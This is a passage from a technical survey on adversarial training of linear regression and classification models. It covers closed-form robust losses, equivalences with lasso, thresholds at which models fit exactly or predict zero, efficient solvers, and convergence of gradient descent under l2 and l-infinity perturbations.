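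| l2 | l2 | $\|w\|_2\le t$ | Second-order cone program | Second-order cone program |
| l1 | l-infinity | $-t\le w_j\le t$ | Linear program | Quadratic program |

All of these are tractable. The logistic loss gives a smooth convex function of the robust margins under the same constraints, and Feng and Paudice use this convexity to analyse l-infinity attacks. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses a specialised method for its linear adversarial regressions: it repeatedly solves a weighted ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution in each round.

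### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score $w_k\cdot x$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss for the correct class $y$ is

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}\exp\big((w_k-w_y)\cdot x\big)\Big).$$

This loss is convex in the weights for every fixed input, so the robust loss is convex in the weights too. The original loss is also convex in the input, but the inner step has to maximise it. For two classes, the sum has one term and the binary formula applies. With three or more, the $\delta$ that most raises one rival class's score may lower another's, and the adversary has to choose a single $\delta$ for all of them.

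With three classes, substituting the dual norm into each term separately can overestimate the robust loss. Let the correct class have weight 0 and its rivals weights 1 and $-1$, with a one-dimensional input $x=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Moving the input to 1 raises the first rival's score by 1 and lowers the second's by 1, so the robust loss is $\ln(1+e+e^{-1})\approx1.41$. The separate substitutions give $\ln(1+2e)\approx1.86$, which is unattainable because the input would have to be at 1 and $-1$ at once.

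The term-by-term formula is still useful as an upper bound:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\;\le\;\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}\exp\big((w_k-w_y)\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w_k-w_y\|_*\big)\Big).$$

This upper bound is convex in the weights and easy to compute. It exceeds the true robust loss by at most $\ln(K-1)$, because the adversary can always target the rival class with the largest term in the sum, and the sum is at most $K-1$ times that term. For ten classes the gap is at most 2.2, which is large when the loss itself is small.

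Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties*, met the same obstacle in models of how travellers choose between car, bus and other options. Their binary formula is exact. For three or more options, they use Jensen's inequality, which bounds a convex function of an average, to get a lower bound on the inner maximum, and they prove a limit on the gap between the two. Because it is a lower bound, a small value does not rule out a damaging change.

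The multi-class hinge loss avoids the problem. It is $\max(0,\,1+(w_k-w_y)\cdot x)$ for the worst rival $k$, and two maxima can change places, so the adversary can optimise against each rival in turn:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{k\ne y}\ 1+(w_k-w_y)\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w_k-w_y\|_*\Big).$$

This form is exact and convex. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives it for a robust last layer on top of a network's features, where the paper's algorithm requires a training problem that is convex in the weights.

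For softmax, how hard the exact robust loss is to compute depends on the attack norm. The loss is convex in $\delta$, so its maximum over a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, occurs at a corner. The l1 ball has only $2d$ corners, each of which puts the whole perturbation on one input coordinate, with either sign. For MNIST that means 1,568 candidates, and each changes every score by a single product, so computing the exact robust loss takes about as much work as a few thousand ordinary predictions at worst.

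The l-infinity box has $2^d$ corners, but the loss depends on $\delta$ only through $K-1$ score differences. The set of differences the adversary can reach is a polytope in $K-1$ dimensions. For three classes it is a polygon with at most $2d$ corners, which is easy to search. For ten classes and 784 pixels it can have about $7\times10^{18}$ corners, far fewer than the box has but still too many to search. The l2 ball has no corners, so an exact method has to search a continuous surface on which gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum.

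### Closed forms for other problems

The dual-norm argument also holds for a model that first applies a fixed matrix $S$ to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\|S^\top w\|_*$, where $S^\top w$ is the weight vector acting on the original input.

Maurya and colleagues study Gaussian graphical models. Such a model uses a matrix $\Omega$ to describe which variables depend directly on each other, and a zero entry marks a pair with no direct link. An attack can change only the term $(x+\delta)\cdot\Omega(x+\delta)$ in the loss. This term is linear in $\Omega$, so the robust loss remains convex in $\Omega$, but the inner problem maximises a convex quadratic. For an l2 attack, they reduce the inner problem to a search over one number $\mu$, and the worst change is $(\mu I-\Omega)^{-1}\Omega x$. For an l-infinity attack, they present a semidefinite program,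 a convex problem over matrices, as the solution. But the program omits the requirement that its matrix have rank one, so in general it gives only an upper bound on the worst case.

Matrix completion fills in missing entries of a table, such as film ratings, by fitting a low-rank matrix to the known entries. Here the adversary changes the known entries. If $R$ is the matrix of errors on those entries and the changes have Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the worst squared loss is $(\|R\|_F+\varepsilon)^2$. The attack adds no penalty on the fitted matrix, because the changes do not multiply any weights. When training already includes a penalty that favours low rank, the attack in effect weakens it, multiplying its strength by $\|R\|_F/(\|R\|_F+\varepsilon)$. If instead each known entry may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the robust loss adds $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute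 errors, and a constant.

For $\pm1$ entries and the hinge loss, the worst change to each entry is $-\varepsilon$ times the sign of the fitted value, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the absolute fitted value to the quantity inside the hinge. Maurya and colleagues give the change as $-\varepsilon$ times the fitted value itself, which is right only when the fitted value is $\pm1$.

### A penalty inside the loss

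The closed forms resemble regularised regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the average squared error. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, and lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set some weights exactly to zero. Writing $r_i$ for the error on example $i$ and expanding the square in the robust objective gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

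The main difference is the middle term, which penalises the norm of the weights in proportion to the average absolute error, so the penalty is strong when the model fits poorly and weak when it fits well. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, points out that this term alone is not convex. It is zero at $w=0$ and wherever the model fits every example exactly, but positive between these points. The sum of the three terms is still convex.

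The middle term does not average out over many examples. For Gaussian data, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the expected robust loss under an l2 attack as

$$\mathcal R+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{2\mathcal R}+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal R$ is half the expected squared error.

Under some conditions the difference from lasso or ridge disappears. Suppose all the targets $y_i$ are positive, the inputs have mean zero, and no prediction exceeds its target in absolute value. Then every error $r_i$ is nonnegative, and the average absolute error is the average of $y_i-w\cdot x_i$, which equals the average target whatever the weights. The middle term becomes a constant times $\|w\|_*$. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the weights that minimise the l-infinity robust objective also solve a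 lasso problem for some $\lambda$. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as the radius and $\lambda$ varied, even where the conditions failed.

To guarantee a small prediction error, lasso needs a $\lambda$ proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, which users seldom know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for l-infinity adversarial training with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\ln d)/n}$ and the largest input value. This radius does not depend on the noise level because it is multiplied by the average absolute error, which already reflects the noise.

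Maurya and colleagues used exact l2 adversarial training to predict how many comments blog posts receive, training on the first 5,000 posts and testing on the last 5,000. It cut the mean squared error from 11.66 to 11.18, while random changes to the inputs left it at 11.66. They did not compare it with ridge regression, so other reasonable ways of shrinking the weights might give the same gain.

Some adversaries do produce a penalty outside the loss. In work that Ribeiro and colleagues build on, Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor studied a regression adversary that can move each column of the data matrix, meaning one input across all examples, by an l2 distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary can line up all the column changes with the vector of errors, so the worst total error is $\|y-Xw\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is the square-root lasso objective. Adversarial training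 instead bounds the change to each row, meaning one example.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also showed that certain robust support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, are equivalent to ordinary regularised ones. This is easiest to see when all the examples share one perturbation budget $c$. The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of lost margin, so the adversary can add at most $c\|w\|_*$ to the total loss. It can add exactly this much by using the whole budget on one example whose margin is already below 1, and such an example always exists if no linear classifier separates the classes. The robust total loss is then the ordinary total hinge loss plus $c\|w\|_*$.

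When each example has its own budget, the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ stays inside the hinge. An example adds nothing to the loss once its margin exceeds $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so large weights may not increase the loss when the classes are well separated.

### When the best weights are zero

A large enough radius makes the regression model give up and predict 0 for every input. To find that radius, move from $w=0$ a small distance $t$ in a direction $u$. The robust loss on example $i$ becomes

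$$\big(|y_i-t\,u\cdot x_i|+t\varepsilon\|u\|_*\big)^2 = y_i^2+2t\big(\varepsilon|y_i|\,\|u\|_*-y_i\,u\cdot x_i\big)+\text{terms of order }t^2.$$

Summing over the examples, the objective does not fall in direction $u$ if $\varepsilon\|u\|_*\sum_i|y_i|\ge u\cdot\sum_i y_ix_i$. The largest value of $u\cdot v$ over all $u$ with $\|u\|_*\le1$ is $\|v\|$, in the original attack norm, since the dual of the dual norm is the norm itself. The inequality therefore holds in every direction exactly when

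$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\big\|}{\sum_i|y_i|}.$$

Because the objective is convex, a point where no direction decreases it is a global minimum, so zero weights are optimal exactly when the radius is at least this large. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this threshold with subgradients. The threshold never exceeds the norm of the largest input, and it can be far smaller because terms with opposite signs cancel. In ridge regression, by contrast, the weights shrink as $\lambda$ grows but do not reach zero at any finite $\lambda$ unless they were zero already.

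The same calculation for the logistic or hinge loss gives the zero-weight threshold $\|\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i\|$, which is the regression formula with labels $\pm1$. Classification also has a lower threshold $\gamma$, the largest radius at which some linear classifier still gets every training example right under attack. Below $\gamma$, scaling up such a classifier's weights drives the robust logistic loss towards 0 without reaching it, so no minimiser exists. Between $\gamma$ and the zero-weight threshold, every nonzero classifier has some example with a negative robust margin, so the loss grows without limit as the weights grow. The minimiser is then finite and nonzero.

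For example, take two one-dimensional examples, $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-3$ with label $-1$. Then $\gamma=1$ and the zero-weight threshold is 2. At radius 1.5 the minimising weight is about 0.91.

### Exact fitting up to a threshold radius

When a regression model has more weights than examples, there are usually many interpolators, meaning weight vectors that fit the training data exactly. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs $x_i$, and suppose its rows are linearly independent, so that an interpolator exists for any targets. Every interpolator has zero errors and robust objective $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, so the best one has the smallest dual norm, $N$. Whether its objective is also lower than that of weights that do not fit exactly depends on the radius $\varepsilon$.

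Duality assigns each target $y_i$ a price $\alpha_i$, the rate at which $N$ rises with that target. The prices satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=N$ and $\|\sum_i\alpha_ix_i\|\le1$. The second condition means that any weights $w$, with errors $r_i$, obey

$$\|w\|_*\;\ge\;w\cdot\sum_i\alpha_ix_i\;=\;\sum_i\alpha_i(y_i-r_i)\;=\;N-\sum_i\alpha_ir_i.$$

An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the robust objective at $w$ is at least

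$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2\;\ge\;\Big(\varepsilon N+\sum_i|r_i|\big(\tfrac1n-\varepsilon|\alpha_i|\big)\Big)^2.$$

If $\varepsilon|\alpha_i|\le1/n$ for every $i$, the right-hand side is at least $\varepsilon^2N^2$, the value at the smallest interpolator, which is therefore optimal. If the inequality fails for some example, giving up a little accuracy on that example saves more in norm than it costs in error. Ribeiro and colleagues accordingly prove that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises the robust objective if and only if

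$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

An exact fit can still minimise the robust loss at a positive radius because the loss has a kink at zero error. Near a perfect fit, an error of size $|r_i|$ adds a term of about $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r_i|$, linear in the error, to the loss on that example. Lasso and ridge use the squared error, which is flat at zero, so any positive $\lambda$ prevents an exact fit. They approach the minimum-norm interpolator only as $\lambda$ tends to 0.

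Two training points are enough to show the jump. Let $x_1=(1,0)$ with target 1 and $x_2=(0,1)$ with target 0.2, under an l-infinity attack. The dual norm is the l1 norm, so both dual variables are 1 and $\bar\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Radius | Weights that minimise the robust objective |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (1, 0.2), an exact fit |
| Exactly 0.5 | Every point between (1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0) |
| 0.6 | (0.54, 0) |
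| 0.833 and above | (0, 0) |

Lasso with $\lambda=0.01$ gives $(0.99, 0.19)$ on the same data, and its weights change continuously with $\lambda$. The last row matches the zero-weight formula, which gives $1/1.2$.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön had already found the abrupt transition in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022). But they stated that some minimiser fits exactly whenever the radius is below the smallest nonzero entry of $X$ in absolute value, which here is 1, twice the true threshold. The 2023 formula corrects this error.

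Multiplying all the targets by a constant leaves the prices, and so the threshold, unchanged. For an l2 attack, $n\bar\varepsilon$ is at least the smallest singular value of $X$, which is small when the inputs are close to linearly dependent. If the inputs have independent standard normal entries and $d$ is much larger than $n$, the prices are roughly $y_i/(\sqrt d\,\|y\|_2)$. This gives

$$\bar\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,\|y\|_2}{n\,\|y\|_\infty},$$

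which lies between $\sqrt d/n$ and $\sqrt{d/n}$. The threshold thus grows like $\sqrt d$, as does the length of a typical input. For l-infinity attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues give wider limits: $n\bar\varepsilon$ lies between the smallest singular value divided by $\sqrt d$ and the largest multiplied by $\sqrt d$.

In the experiments, the threshold relative to the size of a typical input grew with the ratio of weights to examples on every dataset, including synthetic data and wheat genomes. With adversarial training, the training error fell abruptly to zero as the radius dropped below the predicted value, while with lasso and ridge it declined gradually.

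An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the targets. Ribeiro and colleagues show that with enough examples, their prediction guarantee requires a radius above $\bar\varepsilon$, where the model no longer interpolates. In predicting a wheat trait from 1,000 genetic features, the best-tuned lasso and l-infinity adversarial training clearly outperformed the minimum-l1-norm interpolator, and the difference shrank as they added features.

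The norm used in training should also match the attack. At a test radius $\varepsilon'$, the robust root-mean-square error exceeds the ordinary one by at most $\varepsilon'\|w\|_*$. For l-infinity attacks, $\|w\|_*$ is the l1 norm, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the l2 norm, so the minimum-l2-norm interpolator may do badly against them in high dimension.

### The shape of the l2 least-squares objective

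For l2 attacks, the squared loss and labels $\pm1$, Khoury works out where the robust objective is flat and finds that it is strictly convex almost everywhere. A strictly convex function lies strictly below the straight line between any two of its points, so it has at most one minimiser. Ordinary least squares with more weights than examples is not strictly convex, because the loss is zero for all weights that fit the training data exactly.

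The exceptions follow from the closed form. The objective is an average of squares of $|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and it can fail to be strictly convex along a line segment only if every one of these terms is constant there. The segment must then lie on a ray from the origin, because the l2 norm is strictly convex along any other segment. On the ray towards a vector $v$, each term starts at 1, falls at rate $y_i\,v\cdot x_i$ as the error shrinks and rises at rate $\varepsilon\|v\|_2$ as the norm grows. The two rates are equal for every example exactly when $v$, suitably scaled, is an interpolator of norm $1/\varepsilon$. The objective then keeps its value at zero weights all the way from the origin to that interpolator.

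Let $X^\dagger y$ be the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm. The number of flat segments depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with $1/\|X^\dagger y\|_2$:

| Case | Where strict convexity fails |
|---|---|
| No interpolator exists | Nowhere |
| $\varepsilon>1/\|X^\dagger y\|_2$ | Nowhere |
| $\varepsilon=1/\|X^\dagger y\|_2$ | On the segment from the origin to $X^\dagger y$ |
| $\varepsilon<1/\|X^\dagger y\|_2$ | On segments from the origin to the interpolators of norm $1/\varepsilon$ |

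Khoury's theorem gives two segments in the last case, which is correct when the weights that predict 0 on every training input form a line. If they form a plane or a larger space, the interpolators of norm $1/\varepsilon$ make up a circle or a sphere, and there are infinitely many segments. If zero is the only such weight vector, there are no segments.

The objective is as high on the segments in the last row as at zero weights. Zero is not optimal at such a radius, so the minimiser lies elsewhere and is unique. A whole segment can be optimal only at $\varepsilon=1/\|X^\dagger y\|_2$, as in the one-weight example at radius 1.

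Khoury concludes that any reasonable optimisation algorithm reaches the same weights in adversarial training, but not in ordinary training. Khoury illustrates the ordinary case with a dataset in which the first input equals the label, two further inputs are always 1, and each example has a few inputs that are 0 in every other example. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, fit these data with weights that label every new example positive. Even where that label is correct, the size of the input change needed to flip it shrinks to 0 as the dataset grows. Plain gradient descent reaches $X^\dagger y$, which still classifies new examples correctly under l2 changes of nearly 1 and l-infinity changes of about $1/4$.

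With l2 adversarial training at a small enough radius, both kinds of algorithm should reach $X^\dagger y$. The largest such radius depends on the class balance. Radii up to 1 are small enough when the classes are of equal size, but the limit is about 0.2 in a large dataset with nine positive examples for every negative one.

Neither method recovers the obvious solution, which puts weight 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest and tolerates changes of up to 1 in both norms. This is because an l2 penalty always favours weights that are combinations of the training inputs, and the obvious solution is not one. Khoury leaves l-infinity attacks for later work, but the duality argument covers them for this dataset. All feature values lie between $-1$ and 1, so the dual variables $\alpha_i=y_i/n$ satisfy the two conditions with $N=1$. The threshold $\bar\varepsilon$ is therefore 1, and the obvious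 solution is a minimiser of l-infinity adversarial training at every radius up to 1.

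## How fast can the convex case be solved?

Generic solvers can minimise the robust objective of a linear model, for example as a linear program for the hinge loss under an l-infinity attack, but they become very slow with tens of thousands of weights. Alternating between attacks and gradient steps, as practitioners do for neural networks, works at any size, but kinks in the objective slow it down. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) gives faster methods for the squared and logistic losses.

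### Regression as repeated ridge regression

The regression method uses an identity for the square of a sum. For positive numbers $c_0,\dots,c_d$,

$$\Big(\sum_k c_k\Big)^2=\min_{p}\ \sum_k\frac{c_k^2}{p_k},$$

where the $p_k$ are positive fractions that sum to 1, and the best choice is $p_k=c_k/\sum_m c_m$. Under an l-infinity attack, the robust loss on example $i$ is the square of $|r_i|+\varepsilon|w_1|+\dots+\varepsilon|w_d|$. With the fractions fixed, the identity turns it into a weighted sum of $r_i^2$ and the $w_j^2$, which is a ridge regression. The method alternates between the best fractions and the best weights. One round goes as follows:

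1. Compute the errors $r_i$ of the current weights $w$, and $S_i=|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.
2. Give example $i$ the importance $a_i=S_i/|r_i|$ and weight $j$ the penalty $b_j=\varepsilon\sum_i S_i/|w_j|$.
3. Replace $w$ by the vector $v$ that minimises $\sum_i a_i(y_i-v\cdot x_i)^2+\sum_j b_j v_j^2$.

Ribeiro and colleagues omit $\varepsilon$ from the formulas in step 2, but the identity requires it. The function in step 3 never goes below the total robust loss and equals it at the current weights, so a round cannot raise the loss. As an error shrinks, its importance grows, which lets the method reach exact fits, and as a weight shrinks, its penalty grows and pushes it towards zero. Adding $10^{-20}$ under a square root prevents division by zero.

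In the one-weight example with $x=y=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first three rounds from $w=0.5$ give weights of $10/11$, $100/101$ and $1000/1001$. The robust loss falls from 0.3025 to 0.0331, 0.0119 and 0.0102. The minimum loss is 0.01, at the kink $w=1$, where gradient steps of fixed size jump back and forth.

Each round solves a linear system, which takes on the order of $d^2n+d^3$ operations, or $n^2d+n^3$ if the system is rearranged. In the paper's largest regression, which predicts a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic markers, the rearranged system needs about 12,000 times fewer operations. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, solving the system approximately with the conjugate gradient method takes even less computation, because it needs only products with the data matrix.

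The solver finished the wheat problem in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general package for convex problems, had not converged after a day. Run times in seconds for smaller problems show a narrower gap:

| Weights | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK | Repeated ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
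| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

The commercial solver MOSEK took only 2.4 times as long as the tailored method at 30,000 weights. The comparison on the full wheat data used only the default solver, so it probably overstates the tailored method's advantage over the best generic software. The advantage over gradient descent is clearer. On one regression problem, 10,000 gradient steps on the closed-form objective came within $10^{-6}$ of the minimum, while 100 rounds with conjugate gradients came within $10^{-10}$. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* uses the same kind of rounds to solve its adversarial regressions.

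Choosing the radius without cross-validation also saves time, because it avoids repeated fits. Ribeiro and colleagues draw random normal target vectors $e$ and set the radius to the 95th percentile of $\|\sum_i e_ix_i\|/\sum_i|e_i|$. By the formula for the zero-weight threshold, the model then predicts 0 for about 95% of pure-noise target vectors. On the wheat data, adversarial training with this radius explained 35% of the variance in the trait, against 38% for a cross-validated lasso, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

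### Classification with one extra variable

For the logistic loss, Ribeiro and colleagues add a variable $t$ that stands in for the penalty:

$$\min_{w,t}\ \frac1n\sum_i\ln\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\rho t}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The constant $\rho>0$ only sets the scale of $t$. A larger $t$ raises the loss, so $\rho t=\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ at a solution, and the problem is equivalent to the original. The objective is now smooth, and the norm's kinks appear only in the constraint.

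Each iteration takes a gradient step on $(w,t)$ and then projects the result onto the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For an l-infinity attack, the projection shrinks every weight towards zero by $\varepsilon\lambda$, stopping at zero, and raises $t$ by $\rho\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ makes $\rho t$ equal $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and sorting the weights by size is enough to find it. For an l2 attack, the projection rescales the weight vector.

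After $k$ iterations, the gap to the minimum is at most of order $1/k$, or $1/k^2$ with momentum, which reuses part of the previous step. The general guarantee for subgradient steps on a function with kinks is only of order $1/\sqrt k$. The reformulation handles only two classes. It also doesn't apply directly to regression, where the absolute error adds another kink.

### Gradient descent under an l2 attack

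Plain gradient descent on the robust loss is simpler, and its speed depends heavily on the attack norm. If some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack, the robust logistic loss has no minimiser. The important questions are then how fast the loss falls and which direction the weights take as they grow.

For l2 attacks, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) begins with an adversarial version of the Perceptron, a classical algorithm for linear classifiers. Let every input have l2 length at most 1, and a unit vector $u$ separate the classes with margin $\gamma>\varepsilon$. The algorithm starts at $w=0$. Whenever the worst change to an example leaves it on the boundary or the wrong side, the algorithm adds the changed input, times its label, to $w$.

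Each addition increases $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma-\varepsilon$, because the attack can reduce the margin of $u$ by at most $\varepsilon$. It increases $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, because the changed input has length at most $1+\varepsilon$ and does not point in the direction of $w$. After $k$ additions,

$$k(\gamma-\varepsilon)\le w\cdot u\le\|w\|_2\le(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

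When the additions stop, every example withstands the attack. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ this takes at most 441 additions, however many inputs there are.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the attacked examples reaches a given margin below $\gamma$ in polynomially many iterations, while gradient descent on the original data can need exponentially many. The gradient steps are also needed, because if each round instead picks an arbitrary classifier that fits all the original and attacked examples so far, the margin can stay small for exponentially many rounds. They prove this by choosing many classifiers whose directions are far enough apart on a sphere that an attack on one does not rule out the others.

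Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) found in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that an l2 attack can also speed up convergence to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. Both ordinary and l2 adversarial training turn the weights towards this direction. The part of $w$ perpendicular to it stays bounded, so the angle between $w$ and this direction shrinks as fast as $\|w\|_2$ grows. In ordinary training, the norm grows like $\ln t$ after $t$ steps. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ reduces the maximum margin per unit of weight from $\gamma$ to $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so the weights must be larger to reach the same loss, and they grow faster.

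If the radius approaches $\gamma$ at the right rate as the number of steps $T$ increases, the error in direction falls like $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\ln T$ for ordinary training. The loss on the original data falls roughly like $e^{-\sqrt T}$ instead of $1/T$. But these rates require a radius just below $\gamma$, and users seldom know $\gamma$ in advance. If the radius exceeds $\gamma$, the problem is no longer separable.

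For other attack norms, Li and colleagues prove convergence only at a rate of $1/\ln t$, and the largest step size their proof allows shrinks like $e^{-\varepsilon\sqrt d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10^6$, that factor is about $10^{-44}$.

### The direction that l-infinity training selects

The l2 norm has a kink only at the origin, and training leaves the origin after the first step. The l1 penalty from an l-infinity attack has a kink wherever any weight is zero. Its subgradient, $\mathrm{sign}(w)$, can have l2 length $\sqrt d$, so a step can be long even when the inputs are short. In the Perceptron argument, $1+\varepsilon$ would become $1+\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

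Feng and Paudice nevertheless prove that gradient descent on l-infinity logistic regression selects the same direction for every constant step size $\eta>0$. That direction maximises the smallest robust margin among weight vectors of l2 length 1:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

If this maximum, $\gamma_\varepsilon$, is positive, then after $t$ steps the weights, scaled to unit length, are within a distance of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ of this direction. This result improves on the $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ bound that follows from the earlier work and removes the restriction on step size.

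In the proof, Feng and Paudice split the weights into parts parallel and perpendicular to the selected direction. The parallel part grows at least like $\ln(t)/\gamma_\varepsilon$. To bound the perpendicular part, they use convexity to compare the run with a sequence of reference points whose loss is easy to calculate. The comparison leaves an error equal to the sum of the squared step lengths. A large $\eta$ increases this sum, but it stays finite because the steps shrink as the model becomes more confident.

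Two examples show that the rate is tight. Let $x_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both with label $+1$, and let $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$. Ordinary training turns the weights towards $(2,1)$. As long as both weights are positive, the attack subtracts $\tfrac14$ from each coordinate, giving $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, so adversarial training turns the weights towards $(1,0)$. Both examples increase the first weight, which grows like $4\ln t$. Only the second example increases the second weight, and its influence fades as the model fits it better, so that weight grows like $4\ln\ln t$. The ratio of the second weight to the first therefore shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

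### One example that defeats every step size

Knowing that the direction converges reveals little about the loss after a limited number of steps. For ordinary logistic regression on separable data, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues had earlier shown that with a step size proportional to the number of steps $T$, the loss jumps up and down at first, then decreases steadily to about $1/T^2$.

Feng and Paudice show that l-infinity training has no comparable guarantee. For every radius $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2 and every $T>64/\varepsilon$, they construct a separable dataset on which gradient descent from zero weights still has a loss above $\ln(1+\varepsilon/192)$ after $T$ steps, whatever the constant step size. The dataset consists of one example with label $+1$:

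$$x=\big(2,\ \tfrac1q,\ \dots,\ \tfrac1q\big),\qquad q=4T^2,$$

with $q^2=16T^4$ of the tiny coordinates. Together they have length 1, so the whole input has length $\sqrt5$ regardless of $T$. The solution is obvious: put all the weight on the first coordinate, which no attack below 2 can cancel.

Gradient descent moves the other weights away from zero. The first step makes each of them slightly positive, since the tiny coordinates are positive. The attack can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$, far more than $1/q$, so the next step pushes each of these weights to a negative value of order $\eta\varepsilon$. The step after that pushes them back up. They keep oscillating, always equal to one another, and their contributions to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ add up.

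The first coordinate adds at most $4\eta T$ to the robust margin in $T$ steps. Once the step size is large enough, the oscillating weights subtract at least $\eta\varepsilon T^2/2$, even when they are closest to zero. With a smaller step size, the oscillations are less harmful, but the first weight can't grow enough in $T$ steps.

The proof gives stronger bounds than the theorem. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $T=1000$, its two cases divide at a step size of about $10^{-4}$. The loss after 1,000 steps is at least 0.51 below that step size and at least 24 above it. As $T$ grows, the bound for the best step size rises towards 0.69, the loss at zero weights, so gradient descent makes almost no progress.

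Convexity doesn't prevent this because its guarantee depends on the step being short enough. If $F$ is convex and $g$ is a subgradient at $w$, a step $-\eta g$ is sure to bring the weights closer to a better point $u$ only if

$$\eta<\frac{2\big(F(w)-F(u)\big)}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

In this example $\|g\|_2^2$ is of order $\varepsilon^2T^4$, and steps that short don't get far in $T$ iterations.

The theorem is consistent with convergence on a fixed dataset, because the example changes with $T$. If training continues on any one of these datasets, the loss tends to 0 at a rate of about $1/t$, but it rises infinitely often along the way. These rises occur even between points where the loss has a gradient, so choosing a different subgradient at the kinks wouldn't remove them.

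The construction needs about 19 million inputs in its smallest case and 16 trillion when $T=1000$. It rules out only guarantees that hold for all dimensions at once, and only for constant step sizes.

The obstacle also comes from the algorithm, not the convex problem. The projected method with the extra variable $t$ does well on the same example. When it starts from zero, the standard guarantee is that after $k$ steps of size $1/L$ the loss is at most $F(u)+L\|u\|_2^2/(2k)$ for any allowed point $u$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant. With $\rho=\sqrt5$, $L$ is at most 2.5. For $\varepsilon=1$, choosing $u$ with a first weight of 4.35 and zeros elsewhere shows that the robust loss is below 0.042 after 1,000 steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of tiny coordinates. The projection sets small weights exactly to zero, whereas subgradient steps keep overshooting.

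### Smoothing the attack

Another remedy is to weaken the attack near the kinks. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, multiply the worst change to an input by

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2+\xi^2}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input and $\xi$ is a small constant. Where the gradient is large, the attack is almost unchanged. Where it is near zero, the attack nearly vanishes, so the worst change no longer jumps from one side of the ball to the other.

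Xing and colleagues show that the expected loss of linear regression under an l2 attack is smooth and convex when the data are normally distributed. If the parameter $\xi$ shrinks slowly enough as the dataset grows, gradient descent lowers this loss at every step and approaches the smallest possible robust loss. Convergence is slow because the step size has to be proportional to $\xi$, and the number of steps grows like $1/\xi$. Their result for l-infinity attacks requires even smaller steps and more iterations.

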